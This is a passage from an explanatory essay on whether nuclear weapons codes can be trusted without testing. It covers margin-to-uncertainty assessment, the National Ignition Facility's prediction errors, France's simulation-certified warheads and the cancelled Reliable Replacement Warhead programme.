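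The homeowner with the heating program could have a similar problem. Suppose the house burned 100 units of fuel last winter, and the program can account for only 90. The owner could add a line called "other losses" and set it to 10. The totals would balance, but the owner still wouldn't know where the heat had gone. After fitting new windows, the owner couldn't tell whether the line should stay at 10, fall to 5 or disappear.

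Designers could tolerate a gap like this as long as new tests let them check whether a correction still held. According to Livermore's own account, which Miller quotes, the problem became important when those tests ended in 1992. Designers could not tell whether a correction that nobody understood would change as the warheads aged.

Livermore searched for an explanation for decades. In Physics Today's *LLNL Physicist Omar Hurricane wins prestigious E.O. Lawrence Award* (2009), Miller, by then the laboratory's director, says that he worked on an anomaly in weapons physics nearly thirty years earlier and that attempts to find a physics-based model failed for years because the physics was so complex. Hurricane won the prize for leading a Livermore team that resolved it. Neither that article nor the prize citation, DOE Office of Science's *Omar Hurricane, 2009*, names the anomaly, but it was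 almost certainly the energy balance problem, which was equally old, belonged to the same laboratory, and appears on Livermore's list of its achievements.

Hurricane described three steps, which took about a decade. The team identified the physical processes responsible, which involved "two vastly different areas of physics", then built computational tools to make predictions about them, and ran experiments to test the predictions. He compared this to the study of gravity, in which physicists must recognise that gravity keeps the planets in their orbits, calculate those orbits, and check them against the sky.

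The physics of the solution remains secret. Livermore says only that it developed the first three-dimensional quantitative model of energy balance in an exploding weapon. Bruce Goodwin, who ran its weapons programme, said the work gave the laboratory a predictive model of warhead performance across a wide range of conditions in the stockpile.

A later finding makes it less clear how complete the solution was. In 2013, four years after the prize, code developers were still calibrating their energy-flow calculations for each problem, they told the National Research Council. Both accounts could be right, because a team may understand why the energy seemed to go missing and have a good model of it while the codes designers use every day still need calibration for other reasons. The people who praised the solution in public also had reasons to present it favourably, since Miller had nominated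 Hurricane for the prize and Goodwin ran the programme.

Old tests revealed the problem, since no experiment on a single process would have shown that the energy of a whole weapon did not add up. They also provide data from whole explosions for testing a proposed solution. But scientists had the test record for decades without finding an explanation, and Miller credits the solution to advances in theory, better simulation and new experiments.

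### Margins and uncertainties

Even a much better code gives an uncertain answer, so the laboratories need a way to decide whether the answer is good enough. Since the early 2000s they have used the ratio of a warhead's margin, M, to its uncertainty, U. The margin is the expected performance minus the minimum required, and the uncertainty is how far that estimate could be wrong.

The weapons labs calculate the ratio of margin (M) to uncertainty (U) at several points in the explosion, which they call performance gates. For example, the primary has to release enough energy to drive the secondary. Suppose the code gives an expected performance of 100 units at one gate, where the minimum is 70, so M is 30. The ratio is then 2 if U is 15, and 0.75 if U is 40.

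U has two parts, because the actual performance may be lower than expected and the actual minimum may be higher. The table splits each invented value of U into these two parts.

| | Small uncertainty | Large uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Expected performance | 100 | 100 |
| Minimum required | 70 | 70 |
| Margin, M | 30 | 30 |
| Performance could be lower by | 10 | 25 |
| Minimum could be higher by | 5 | 15 |
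| Uncertainty, U | 15 | 40 |
| Ratio, M/U | 2 | 0.75 |
| Performance in the worst case | 90 | 75 |
| Minimum in the worst case | 75 | 85 |

With the small uncertainty, the warhead passes the gate even if both estimates are as wrong as they could be, because 90 is above 75. With the large uncertainty, it might fail, because 75 is below 85. The expected performance is the same in both cases, so a designer who looked only at the margin would see no difference.

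The ratio is most useful for following a warhead over time. Suppose a component weakens so that the margin falls from 30 by 1 unit a year while U stays at 15. The ratio drops from 2 to 1 in 15 years, and the laboratory can plan to replace the component well before then. It can also raise the ratio by increasing the margin or reducing the uncertainty. Miller says the laboratories increase margins whenever they can. Better data can reduce the uncertainty, and cutting U from 30 to 15 improves the ratio as much as raising M from 30 to 60.

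Old tests are used mainly to estimate U. Designers estimate part of U by varying the code's inputs, such as material properties, within the limits of what scientists know, and seeing how much the answer changes. This can't reveal an error in the model itself. According to the National Academies reviewers, that error can be measured only by comparison with experiment, and for the whole weapon the laboratories often used underground tests. The laboratories set the code's adjustable parameters to values that seemed reasonable and best fit a chosen set of data, simulated the tests, and recorded how far the results were from the measurements.

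Suppose designers do this for eight tests of similar devices, and the worst miss is 10 units. This supports the 10 in the table's first column. If the worst miss were 25, U would be 25 + 5 = 30, and the ratio would fall from 2 to 1, even though the warhead had not changed. If designers chose the knob settings because they fitted those same eight tests, the misses will probably understate the code's error. The tests also show the code's error only for those eight devices. The reviewers found no clear way, without relying heavily on expert judgement, to assess how close a new problem is to past experience or whether the code's error there will be similar.

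The reviewers' overall verdict in 2009 was favourable. They called the method "a sound and valuable framework" and said it had led the laboratories, which had previously concentrated on margins, to pay more attention to uncertainty as well. They mostly criticised how the laboratories estimated U. The laboratories had put much of their effort into varying inputs and did not, in practice, estimate the errors caused by dividing a weapon into cells of limited size. Those errors were mixed with errors in the physics, so when a simulation did not match a test, designers could blame the wrong cause. The list of gates was also incomplete.

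The laboratories had not agreed whether U, the uncertainty, should mean one standard deviation or two. A standard deviation measures how widely values spread around their average. If one standard deviation is 15 and the margin is 30, the ratio of margin to uncertainty is 2 under the first definition and 1 under the second. The reviewers also warned that a few ratios could not convey everything an assessment needs.

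They also wanted the laboratories to separate two kinds of uncertainty that can give the same estimate of a warhead's reliability. Suppose manufacturing variations cause one warhead in ten to fail. Using two warheads raises the chance that at least one works to 99 per cent. Suppose instead that the warheads are all alike, and there is a 10 per cent chance that scientists have misjudged some property of a material and none of them will work. Using two leaves the chance at 90 per cent. An error in a code is of the second kind because it affects every warhead of the type, so comparing codes with old tests is especially important.

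### The annual assessment

When the government gave up testing, it created a formal annual assessment of the stockpile, in which the laboratories bring all this evidence together. As Miller describes the process, the teams responsible for each warhead present their evaluation to their laboratory's director, who also hears from a team at the other design laboratory and from an internal group whose job is to find faults. The directors of the three weapons laboratories and the commander of US Strategic Command, which would use the weapons, must then each report to the president, through the secretaries of energy and defence, on whether the country needs a nuclear test. The Department of Energy counted 19 assessments by 2015, and according to Miller they have continued to find that a test is not technically required.

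When President Clinton sent the test ban treaty to the Senate, he attached a safeguard. If the secretaries of defense and energy could no longer certify high confidence in a weapon type they considered critical, the president would be prepared, in consultation with Congress, to withdraw from the treaty and carry out whatever tests were needed.

The assessors' independence therefore matters, and critics doubt it. Mark Schneider, whose call for renewed testing Miller answered in 2025, wrote that certification had become "a quasi-political exercise" and that the laboratories had vested interests. Miller replies that the reviews he took part in were intense and that the reviewers did their own work on the same data. He accepts that the result is expert judgement rather than proof, which was also true when the United States still tested. He considers overconfidence the laboratories' main risk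 and recommends an outside review with access to all the classified data. The last such review took place in 1999.

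## Do the codes work only because of past tests?

The claim that weapons codes work only because of past tests could mean that the laboratories could not have built the codes without tests, that nobody could trust the codes today without the test record, or that the test record is enough to justify trusting them. Each claim needs its own evidence. Someone could believe that designers needed tests to write the codes but could now throw the data away. George Miller believes that the old data are essential but were never sufficient by themselves.

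### Could the laboratories have built the codes without tests?

A state can calculate how a nuclear weapon will behave before it has exploded one. According to CEA's *Les 20 ans du programme Simulation* (2016), the success of France's first test, in the Sahara in 1960, drew partly on complex calculations that scientists ran on early Bull computers. (CEA is the French atomic energy commission, and its military directorate designs the country's warheads.)

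Tests then made the codes much better. French engineers gradually added instruments that recorded more than the yield. Physicists used the measurements to improve their models, and mathematicians wrote more elaborate codes to predict the results of the next test. CEA calls this a virtuous circle. The American codes developed in much the same way, and their scaling factors and knobs came directly from test results.

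The laboratories therefore needed explosive tests to develop their current codes, but the codes can become less dependent on those tests. CEA plans to replace models fitted to experiments with laws that scientists calculate from physics at the smallest scale and can check with laboratory experiments. Miller reports that the American laboratories have already replaced some adjustable parameters with physics models based on data. When scientists replace a number obtained by matching an old test with a laboratory measurement, the new number does not depend on that test. Designers still have to find out whether it gives the right answer in a calculation of the whole weapon.

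### Could anyone trust the codes without the record?

According to France's CEA, each laboratory experiment checks one part of the calculation, and none can check all the equations at once. Only the results of the old tests check them all together, and in that respect CEA calls them "irremplaçables", or irreplaceable.

The homeowner with the heating program could have the same problem. Even if the owner tests the boiler in a workshop and each window in a laboratory, and gets every figure right, the program may still underestimate the winter bill, because a lit boiler draws cold air in around the windows. That draught appears only when the parts work together, so only the bill for the whole house can reveal it.

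American practice follows the same reasoning. John Hopkins and David Sharp, two Los Alamos scientists, write in *The Scientific Foundation for Assessing the Nuclear Performance of Weapons* (*Issues in Science and Technology*, 2019) that the laboratories increasingly calibrate their simulations to non-nuclear experiments, but accept a simulation only if it also agrees with the old nuclear test data for the device in question. Drell, Callan and colleagues reviewed the plans for the new programme as independent advisers to the government. In *Science Based Stockpile Stewardship* (1994), they urged it to create a national archive of information from all past tests before the designers retired.

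Miller writes that stewardship is valid as long as changes to a warhead are "well grounded in the past nuclear test data base" and leave sufficient margin. This agrees with the National Academies' finding that calibrated methods do not predict outside the range of their data.

Of the three claims, this one has the best support, because people on both sides of the dispute over new tests accept it. Hopkins and Sharp want new tests, so they have a reason to stress how much the codes depend on testing. CEA and Miller defend programmes that do without new tests, and it would help their case to say that the codes no longer need the old ones. Yet they call the old tests indispensable, though only for checking the whole calculation, and neither treats them as the only reason to trust a warhead.

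### Is the record enough?

Miller writes that nuclear weapons "were never certified by nuclear tests". There were too few tests to justify confidence on their own, so experts used their judgement to certify weapons, weighing the test data together with simulations, non-nuclear experiments and margins.

Miller put it differently in 1987, when he and his colleagues told Congress in a report that testing was "the most important step in product certification". But they also acknowledged that no weapon was ever thoroughly tested, and that the United States usually tested a design fewer than ten times during its 20-year life.

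So few tests could establish little about a design's reliability as a statistical sample. Suppose the laboratories tested a design seven times and it worked every time. If a fraction *p* of the warheads would fail, the chance of seven successes is (1 − *p*)⁷. A design with a failure rate of 10 per cent would therefore pass all seven tests about 48 per cent of the time. The chance falls to 5 per cent only when the failure rate reaches about 35 per cent, so at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence, seven successes rule out only failure rates above that.

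| Tests, all successful | Failure rates ruled out at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 7 | above 35% |
| 8 | above 31% |
| 29 | above 10% |
| 59 | above 5% |
| 299 | above 1% |

To rule out a failure rate above 1 per cent, the United States would have needed 299 successful tests of a single design, more than a quarter of all the tests it ever conducted.

The calculation is too harsh in that it counts each test only as a pass or a fail. If seven devices gave yields within 3 per cent of one another and the minimum acceptable yield was 30 per cent lower, a designer would have good reason to think failures were rare. But that conclusion depends on knowing the minimum and understanding why yields vary, which designers learn mostly from simulations and other experiments.

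In another respect, the calculation is too generous because it treats the tests as random samples of the deployed warhead. A former chief scientist of the US nuclear weapons agency explains in NTI's *How the U.S. Maintains Its Nuclear Arsenal* that the tests used special devices fitted with instruments. Designers usually meant them to succeed, not to find the limits of performance. The geophysicist Jeanloz (2000), in *Science Based Stockpile Stewardship*, also concluded that the small number of tests limited their value for monitoring reliability. He thought basic research on ageing, combined with close inspection of the weapons, was technically a better method.

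The table applies only to faults that some warheads have and others lack. A single test under the right conditions would expose a fault shared by every warhead of a type, as the cold test of the W80 did. People who ask whether a warhead still works after forty years are mostly worried about shared faults. The test record is weak on these because, as Hopkins and Sharp point out, the vast majority of it comes from newly made devices.

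Thomas Scheber, a former Pentagon official, called the claim that a thousand tests provide sufficient data "partially true" at a December 2025 symposium, published in the National Institute for Public Policy's *Should the United States Resume Nuclear Testing?* (2026). Most tests explored new concepts, and testing stopped so abruptly that the laboratories had no chance to run tests designed to check the codes they were about to write. He also described a warhead, still in the stockpile, that failed a test before 1992 for unexplained reasons. The laboratories changed its design and servicing, but no test has confirmed that the changes worked. Scheber said he had not had access to details of warhead reliability for several years.

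The history of the stockpile is another reason not to rely on past test data alone. Miller and colleagues reported in 1987 that a third of the designs deployed since 1958 had later needed nuclear tests to resolve problems, and that testing had uncovered the problem in three-quarters of those cases. So for about one design in four, a test revealed a fault in a weapon that experts had considered adequately tested when it entered service.

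### The exchange between Schneider and Miller

In September 2025 Mark Schneider, a former Pentagon official at the National Institute for Public Policy, published a paper arguing that stewardship cannot replace testing. Miller replied two months later. He had once held a similar view, and he quotes his 1992 warning to Congress that the country was not ready for much tighter limits on tests.

Schneider compares stewardship to putting new aircraft into service without flight-testing them. Miller responds that almost all modern aircraft fly as designed the first time, and that refurbished warheads are no more new than "a refurbished 1980's Chevrolet". The United States tested every type of warhead now in its stockpile, so a better comparison is an old airliner with rebuilt engines that has been tested on the ground but not flown since the work. Miller's comparison is less convincing for the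 designs that the laboratories are now beginning to consider, which he says differ in some details from anything tested.

Schneider and Miller also disagree about whether anyone can predict how an aged warhead will perform. Schneider repeats Hopkins and Sharp's claim that nobody has demonstrated this ability and that nobody can without tests. Miller answers that the programme makes such predictions regularly. Scientists measure some effects of ageing directly, such as changes in the chemical explosive. They study others by comparing aged and unaged material, or in smaller experiments where the equations are known to hold at any scale. They then compare the uncertainty with the margin. Miller says they have judged the risk to be minimal in every case so far, much like the compromises engineers accepted when they adapted a deployed warhead for a test.

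The two sides mean different things by a prediction. Hopkins and Sharp want a track record of scientists using a code to forecast results and then checking whether the forecasts were right. Miller has described good checks on the separate parts of a warhead, but Hopkins and Sharp are right that the programme has no results to compare with its forecasts for a whole aged warhead.

How much this matters depends on whether small changes have small effects. Hopkins and Sharp say this isn't guaranteed, and the unexplained shortfalls of the W68 and W84 support them. The main protection is a large margin, which allows for some unforeseen effects. Schneider claims safety rules prevent the laboratories from making warheads more robust. Miller says the laboratories have other ways to increase margins, but the details that would settle the question are secret.

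Schneider's historical evidence comes from the 1958–1961 testing moratorium. At the National Institute for Public Policy symposium, he said that four designs in the 1961 stockpile had problems that only further tests could resolve, and that many of the W47 warheads for the Polaris missile would have been duds. He also quoted Tom Ramos, a Livermore weapons designer, who wrote that a good percentage of the warheads deployed during the moratorium had fatal defects.

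Miller replies that much of this history dates from early in the development of the modern stockpile and that such problems are extremely unlikely to recur. This is reasonable for Polaris, because those warheads were new and today's types have all been tested. It is less convincing for the W84, because Miller managed its development and its shortfall was recent in 1987. He now writes that the laboratories have explained many old anomalies, but he doesn't list them.

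Schneider and Miller compare different things on cost. Schneider argues that one year's operating budget for the National Ignition Facility would pay for enough testing to assure the whole stockpile. Miller puts that budget at about $400 million and the 1985 testing budget at $1.65 billion in today's money. He adds that new regulations would raise the cost of testing further, and that paying for a return to testing would decimate the existing programme. But the 1985 budget covered a full year of testing, when the United States carried out about 15 tests a year. Each test therefore cost roughly $110 million, so $400 million would buy three or four, not counting the cost of reopening the test site. Those could check only a few warhead types, each under one set of conditions, which would fall well short of assuring the whole stockpile.

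Miller shares his opponents' worry about overconfidence, and asks whether the people judging the stockpile understand what they do not know. He thinks a few demonstration tests would make overconfidence worse, because they would probably succeed. The table supports him in part, since an eighth success after seven lowers the failure rate the tests can rule out from 35 to only 31 per cent. A test of an aged warhead could still be valuable because it might expose a shared fault. Miller accepts that an extensive programme, with difficult designs and some failures, would deal effectively with overconfidence, but he judges it unnecessary and not worth the cost.

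Schneider (2025) warned in *President Trump Is Correct About Adversary Nuclear Testing* that within a decade or two the United States could field a dud and lose one of the three legs of its nuclear forces (land-based missiles, submarines and bombers), but he gave no calculation for that timeframe. John Browne, a supporter of stewardship who directed Los Alamos from 1997 to 2003, accepted in *Nuclear Stockpile Reliability*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that tests would increase technical confidence. But he asked how much they would harm overall national security, since other states might test too. He suggested an independent review instead, as Miller later did.

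### A prediction with no close precedent

Designers at Livermore's National Ignition Facility have had the kind of failures that Miller thinks keep them humble. The facility also offers a rare public case of scientists using codes to predict something nobody had done in a laboratory, then finding out whether they were right.

The facility aims 192 laser beams into a small gold cylinder. Its most energetic shots deliver about 2 megajoules, roughly the energy in a pound of TNT. The inside of the cylinder gives off X-rays, which burn away the outside of a tiny capsule of fusion fuel. The recoil drives the rest of the capsule inwards and compresses the fuel. If the fuel becomes hot and dense enough, it ignites.

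A 1997 National Academy of Sciences report said ignition appeared likely, although the panel's members privately put the odds at 50/50, according to a scientist whom Miller cites. Scientists used their codes to design targets meant to ignite and to work out how fast the capsule had to collapse. The attempt, which the *Review of the National Ignition Campaign 2009-2012* covers, began with full laser targets in September 2009. Dunne (2012) dates the first shot with a frozen layer of fusion fuel to September 2010 and the start of precision tuning to May 2011. The team spent about half the three years installing and testing equipment, so it had less time for ignition shots than the dates suggest.

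The campaign ended in September 2012 without ignition. Reviewers for the Department of Energy found no systematic fault in the lasers or how the team ran them. They wrote that the targets "do not perform in the manner that the codes and models had predicted". Less of the laser's energy reached the capsule than expected, the capsule's surface burned away differently, and it collapsed more slowly than the speed predicted to be necessary for ignition. Material from the shell also mixed into the fuel, which cools the fuel.

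Scientists could adjust their codes to match these shots afterwards. *A high-resolution integrated model of the National Ignition Campaign cryogenic layered experiments* describes how they did this for the shots of June 2011. They changed the simulated laser power until the code reproduced the measured shock timing and collapse speed, and tuned another part of the model to match the shape. Weapon designers had used knobs in the same way. The adjusted simulation gave scientists a better starting point for the next design, but it did not by itself explain why the real capsule had received less energy than predicted.

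Over the following years, the team changed both the codes and the targets. Osolin (2015), in *New NIF Implosion Models Reduce Discrepancies*, reported that simulations including newly identified effects came significantly closer to the measurements. The team strengthened the early part of the laser pulse and sent three shocks through the capsule instead of four. It later replaced the plastic capsules with ones made of dense, diamond-like carbon. A presentation by Kritcher, a Livermore designer, describes how each new piece of understanding led to the next improvement.

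According to *Influence of mass ablation on ignition and burn propagation in layered fusion* (2022), a successful shot in 2017 released 0.048 megajoules and one in February 2021 released 0.17. In August 2021 a nearly identical capsule released 1.39 megajoules, about eight times as much as the February shot. Physicists regard it as the first capsule to ignite, although it released less energy than the lasers delivered. On 5 December 2022 the lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules and the fuel released 3.15. People usually mean this result when they say that the facility achieved ignition. A few months earlier, McCall (2022) had written in *Cloud and Microjet Mix* that nobody had explained the low yields in detail.

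The facility now ignites capsules routinely, but its scientists still have to adjust the codes. *Resolving discrepancies in bang-time predictions for indirect-drive ICF experiments on the NIF* (2025) reports that peak fusion consistently comes 400 to 700 trillionths of a second later than the simulations predict. Designers correct for this with multipliers that reduce the X-ray drive in the code. The paper says the codes were critical to achieving ignition but are "not yet truly predictive". To find the cause of the discrepancy, the team fired a series of smaller targets, starting with a simple one, each more complex than the last.

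### What the laser results mean for warheads

The codes correctly predicted that the facility could ignite a capsule, but they were wrong about which capsule would ignite. If the laboratory had had to vouch for a design in 2010 from simulation alone, it would probably have vouched for one that did not ignite. The errors were also hard to detect within the code. The designers learned of them from the shots and needed ten more years of shots and redesign to overcome them.

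Miller is more optimistic, writing that ignition gives confidence in the stewardship approach because the team achieved it with the same combination of simulation, measurement and materials science. This is a fair judgement of the approach as a whole, including its experiments. But ignition gives less reason to trust a code when the complete system cannot be tested, because the ignition team could always fire another complete target.

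Predicting ignition differs from predicting how a warhead will perform, and most of the differences make the warhead easier to predict. Nobody had ignited a capsule in a laboratory before, whereas the warhead types that the laboratories maintain worked when tested. The warhead codes have to predict the effect of a change to a working device, which is a much smaller step. A warhead also has no laser, so it has no direct counterpart to the loss of laser energy on the way to the capsule. And the ignition team was working near the limit of what its lasers could drive, where a small shortfall determines the result, as the two nearly identical capsules of 2021 showed. Warhead designers try to stay well away from such thresholds, and when the margin looks thin they can often increase it.

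But the people responsible for a warhead find it harder to detect their mistakes. If they misjudge how close an ageing primary has come to a threshold, no failed nuclear test will reveal the error, and the next annual assessment will rely on the same codes.

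## Can a new warhead enter service on simulation alone?

The United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima without having tested its design. *QMU and the RRW Program*, a chapter of the National Academies' 2009 review of how the laboratories assess warheads, notes that the designers of the first bombs had no test data and still predicted the yield to within a factor of two. A state that wants to deploy a new warhead without testing it now needs a much better prediction, because a modern primary that released half its expected energy might fail to set off the secondary.

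France has put two warheads into service without exploding either in a test. The United States designed a warhead that it hoped to certify without a test, but abandoned it and is now developing others.

### France prepares for a ban

CEA began considering in 1989 how laboratory experiments might replace nuclear tests. In 1991, with the defence ministry's agreement, it launched a programme called PALEN, from the French for "preparation for a limitation of nuclear tests". According to CEA, PALEN brought together work that was already partly under way, so that France would be ready if international events forced it to cut testing sharply. President François Mitterrand suspended French tests in April 1992, sooner than CEA had expected and without really consulting it.

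PALEN had four parts. CEA would model the physics of a weapon more accurately, write better codes and buy the computers to run them, check the results with laboratory experiments, and invent "robust" designs. CEA defines these as nuclear devices that are not very sensitive to manufacturing variations or to quantities that physicists could not yet model well enough.

The homeowner with the heating program could do something similar. Suppose the program's figure for draughts could be wrong by half in either direction. If it predicts that a leaky house will lose 100 units of heat a winter, 20 of them through draughts, the true total could be anywhere from 90 to 110. The owner could spend years studying draughts, or could build a sealed house that loses only about 2 units to them. The same percentage error would then shift the total by at most 1 unit instead of 10. In terms of margin and uncertainty,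 a robust design reduces the uncertainty without any improvement in the code.

Over decades of testing, French designers had used each round of tests and calculations to get more out of their weapons. The TN 75, a warhead for submarine missiles that they had been designing since 1985, was by CEA's account extremely optimised, especially in its resistance to enemy defences and its small radar signature. François Geleznikoff, then CEA's director of military applications, told members of parliament that because testing had ended, France had to design other, robust devices that it could guarantee without new tests (Assemblée nationale, *Audition de M. François Geleznikoff, directeur des applications militaires du CEA*, 2018).

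Designers use the code to show that a robust design is insensitive to the physics the code handles badly, but the code may be wrong about that too. The owner of the sealed house has the same problem, because the figure of 2 units for draughts also comes from the program. One winter's bill for the finished house would largely settle the question.

### The last French tests

Roger Baléras, the director of military applications when the moratorium began, wanted the equivalent of that bill. He argued that France had to test the robust principle in real explosions and carry out some heavily instrumented physics experiments before it could rely wholly on simulation. CEA had also studied the trouble the United States had resuming tests and certifying new warheads after its moratorium of 1958 to 1961.

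Mitterrand disagreed, and in May 1994 he told an audience from politics, industry and the armed forces that France would develop a complete simulation and use it to produce the weapons it would need around 2010, with no new tests. He said that if this was difficult, it was the scientists' job to do the research. By then, a commission under Admiral Jacques Lanxade, the chief of the defence staff, had recommended more tests.

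President Jacques Chirac, who succeeded Mitterrand in 1995, followed the commission's advice. Between September 1995 and January 1996 France fired six devices in the Pacific, the last of its 210 tests. Five served to validate the move to simulation, and one to certify the TN 75. France then dismantled its test site and signed the test ban treaty.

CEA does not disclose how many of the five shots tested robust designs and how many were physics experiments. Even if all five had tested a single design and succeeded, the pass-or-fail results alone would rule out only failure rates above 45 per cent. The measurements were more useful, because CEA could compare them with the calculations it made before each shot. CEA could also choose the shots knowing they would be its last. The American laboratories could not, because US testing ended abruptly, as Thomas Scheber complained.

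Mitterrand believed France could have managed without the test campaign, and nobody can know whether he was right. The people who called it necessary either ran the weapons programme or commanded the forces that depended on it, and they got the tests they had asked for. But their reasoning was sound, because simulations run on a weak code are not independent evidence that a design tolerates that code's weaknesses.

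### Two warheads that France never exploded

CEA certified the air-launched warhead, the TNA, in 2009 and calls it the world's first nuclear weapon guaranteed by simulation. French aircraft carry it on a cruise missile. The sea-launched warhead, the TNO, received its certificate in 2015 and entered service on submarine missiles in 2016.

For each warhead, CEA relied on what it calls a guarantee standard, which consists of the chain of codes that calculates the whole explosion, its input data, and rules for using it. Because the standard fixes the data and method as well as the code, designers should have less freedom to retune the calculation for each new problem. CEA produced three generations of the standard between 1996 and 2016, each more accurate than the one before.

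The improvement depended on faster computers. CEA's TERA 1 machine performed 5 trillion operations a second in 2001, TERA 10 performed 50 trillion in 2005, and TERA 100 reached 1,300 trillion in 2010. By then CEA had 20,000 times as much computing power as in 1996, which allowed a three-dimensional code to use cells about 12 times narrower.

Even so, the calculations remained coarse. CEA simulates a weapon with tens or hundreds of millions of cells. Spreading 100 million cells evenly gives only about 460 in each direction, so the simulation can't resolve anything narrower than 1/460 of the simulated region. CEA still had to represent the finest details with simplified models, so a design that tolerated errors in those models remained valuable.

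Experiments covered the early part of the explosion better than the nuclear part. An X-ray machine called AIRIX, which began operating at the end of 1999, took images of heavy metal as it imploded, before any nuclear reaction would begin. According to CEA, AIRIX provided all the experiments of this kind that the TNA and TNO needed. For the nuclear phase, CEA was building the Laser Mégajoule, a counterpart to the American National Ignition Facility, but its first experiments took place only in October 2014, five years after CEA had certified the TNA. Until then, CEA had a prototype with four beams instead of 176, along with the results of its old nuclear tests, which it regards as irreplaceable.

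France therefore did guarantee the TNA by simulation, in the sense that nobody ever exploded one, but CEA had already tested the robust principle in the Pacific. France keeps secret how closely the TNA and TNO resemble the devices CEA fired there, so outsiders cannot judge how much the simulation had to add.

The French government has also set limits on what it expects of simulation. CEA's *La mise en œuvre du TICE par la France* (2026) quotes a 2008 defence white paper, which stated that the programme was meant to adapt existing nuclear weapons as they aged, enemy defences improved and technology changed, not to develop new families of them. CEA used the same tools to extend the approved life of the TN 75, France's older, highly optimised warhead, in 2012, 2018 and 2021 without another nuclear test, although that design had itself been tested.

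The programme cost about seven billion euros over its first 20 years. Government economists estimated in 2000 that simulation had cut the cost of guaranteeing the weapons by 60 per cent compared with testing. American planners had expected stewardship to cost about as much as testing.

CEA considers people, rather than computers, the main difficulty for a country that cannot test. Before 1996, a designer who vouched for a weapon had already succeeded in several tests. Today experienced designers train apprentices, who prove themselves by predicting the results of laboratory experiments that each resemble one phase of an explosion. Geleznikoff said the training took five to ten years and that about ten people at most understood a whole weapon. These experts judge whether a new device lies within the range where a standard holds. Each year, fewer of them have seen a nuclear test prove a calculation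 wrong.

### Staying close to tested designs

The United States had no final campaign of this kind, but it had a much larger test record. In the early 2000s some weapon specialists argued that this record could support new weapons as well as old ones. Since the late 1960s American designers had worked on many versions of one general type of weapon, from small battlefield weapons to powerful ones for attacking large areas, and had learned which ideas worked. In the specialists' view, a designer who needed a weapon for a new purpose could start from a similar device that had worked in tests, change its nuclear parts as little as possible, and use codes and non-nuclear experiments to find the effect of the changes. They also thought the designer should not try to make the new weapon smaller or lighter than its predecessors.

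This argument is strongest when only the non-nuclear parts are new. The B61-11, a bomb that penetrates the ground before it explodes, has an existing nuclear package in a new case. Engineers could test the case by dropping it, as often as they could afford. For the nuclear parts, the argument relies on calibrated codes, which are good at comparing a tested device with a slightly altered version. It would not help a designer who wanted to move from family A to B1 in the invented example.

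### The Reliable Replacement Warhead

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Department of Energy agency that runs the US weapons programme, tried to apply this reasoning to a whole warhead. Linton Brooks, who headed the agency, said that designers had placed the existing warheads "very close to performance cliffs", the points beyond which a warhead fails. During the Cold War they had wanted the highest yield from the smallest and lightest warhead. Each small change the laboratories made when replacing old parts took a warhead further from the tested version, and Brooks expected the uncertainty to grow.

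The Congressional Research Service's *The Reliable Replacement Warhead Program* (2009) describes the agency's alternative, a new design that gave up some Cold War performance for wider margins, easier manufacture and greater safety. The Pentagon accepted this tradeoff. Like the French, the Americans wanted a warhead with wide enough margins to certify without a test, but they began designing theirs more than ten years after their last test.

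Livermore won the competition with WR1, a warhead design for a missile. Its designers started from devices that the laboratories had tested and made the primary more powerful, which left more margin for driving the secondary. According to the Federation of American Scientists article *Reliable Replacement Warhead Is a Symptom, Not the Solution*, the laboratories had fully tested the design's nuclear components before 1992. They had not fully tested its combination of parts or its new security features.

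Congress asked JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government on defence, whether the United States could design, build and deploy a new warhead without an explosive test. In the public summary of its 2007 report, JASON wrote that "certification is not yet assured". The Los Angeles Times reported in *Panel says new nuclear warheads need more work* that the group was also concerned about technology meant to make a stolen bomb useless, and wanted a better physical understanding of how it would work.

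*JASON Questions RRW* (Lewis, 2007) quotes JASON's recommendations. The group wanted more non-nuclear experiments than the plan contained, a better understanding of how materials would age, and codes that could predict how a device would fail and where the simulation would stop being valid. It also asked for numerical measures of how closely WR1 was connected to the old test data.

Readers drew different conclusions from JASON's summary. NNSA's *Independent Scientific Review Confirms Technical Approach to RRW* announced that the agency's approach, with more experiments and outside review, could show that the warhead needed no test. Lewis, an arms control specialist, suspected that the original plan might have produced a warhead that nobody could certify without a test, though he called this a first impression. The summary is consistent with both views, because JASON did not rule out certification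 without a test but also did not accept that the agency had shown how to do it.

### How close is close enough?

The National Academies reviewers concluded that the laboratories could, in principle, certify a new weapon without testing it, but only if the design was "close" to devices in the test archive and had good margins. They wanted margins of about three times the uncertainty. They also strongly preferred a design that lay between two successful tests to one outside the range of successful tests.

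The laboratories had no agreed way to measure closeness. One candidate the reviewers mentioned is the Mahalanobis distance, a statistical measure that compares each difference from the tested designs with the amount by which those designs varied among themselves. Suppose the tested designs average 100 on one property, with a typical spread of 10, and 50 on another, with a typical spread of 2. If the two properties vary independently, a new design with the values *x* and *y* lies at a distance of

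√[((*x* − 100)/10)² + ((*y* − 50)/2)²]

from the tested designs. The table applies this to three invented devices.

| Device | First property | Second property | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 110 | 50 | 1 |
| Q | 100 | 56 | 3 |
| R | 90 | 50 | 1 |

P differs from the average by 10 and Q by only 6. But the tested designs hardly varied on the second property, so Q is three times as far away relative to their spread, and designers have much less evidence about designs like it.

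The distance ignores direction. P and R are equally far from the average, but if the device fails when the first property drops below 85, R has moved closer to failure and P further from it. The reviewers therefore wrote that closeness depended on the direction of a change as well as its size. They suggested that the laboratories check any definition of closeness against past warheads that had not performed as expected, and against the changes that had fixed them.

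A more serious weakness is that the distance includes only the properties someone has thought to list. Experts could not explain the low yields of the W68 and W84 from the differences they knew about, so a distance calculated from those differences would have been reassuringly small.

The reviewers also warned that raising one margin can lower another. For example, a change that makes a primary more powerful may make it less safe in an accident. New safety and security features can add ways to fail that the old tests didn't cover. The reviewers thought the plan for WR1 assumed too readily that its non-nuclear experiments would succeed. They suggested designing an experiment that ought to behave abnormally and checking that it did, which would show that the designers knew where performance drops sharply.

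### Why Congress ended the programme

Congress created the Reliable Replacement Warhead program with $9 million that the administration had not requested for fiscal year 2005. Funding reached $35.8 million in 2007, and NNSA asked for $88.8 million for 2008. In June 2007 the House of Representatives voted to remove all the money, arguing that the country first needed to reassess its nuclear weapons strategy. JASON's doubts can't explain that vote, because its summary is dated 29 August. Congress provided no money for the warhead in 2008 or 2009, and the Obama administration cancelled the program in its 2010 budget.

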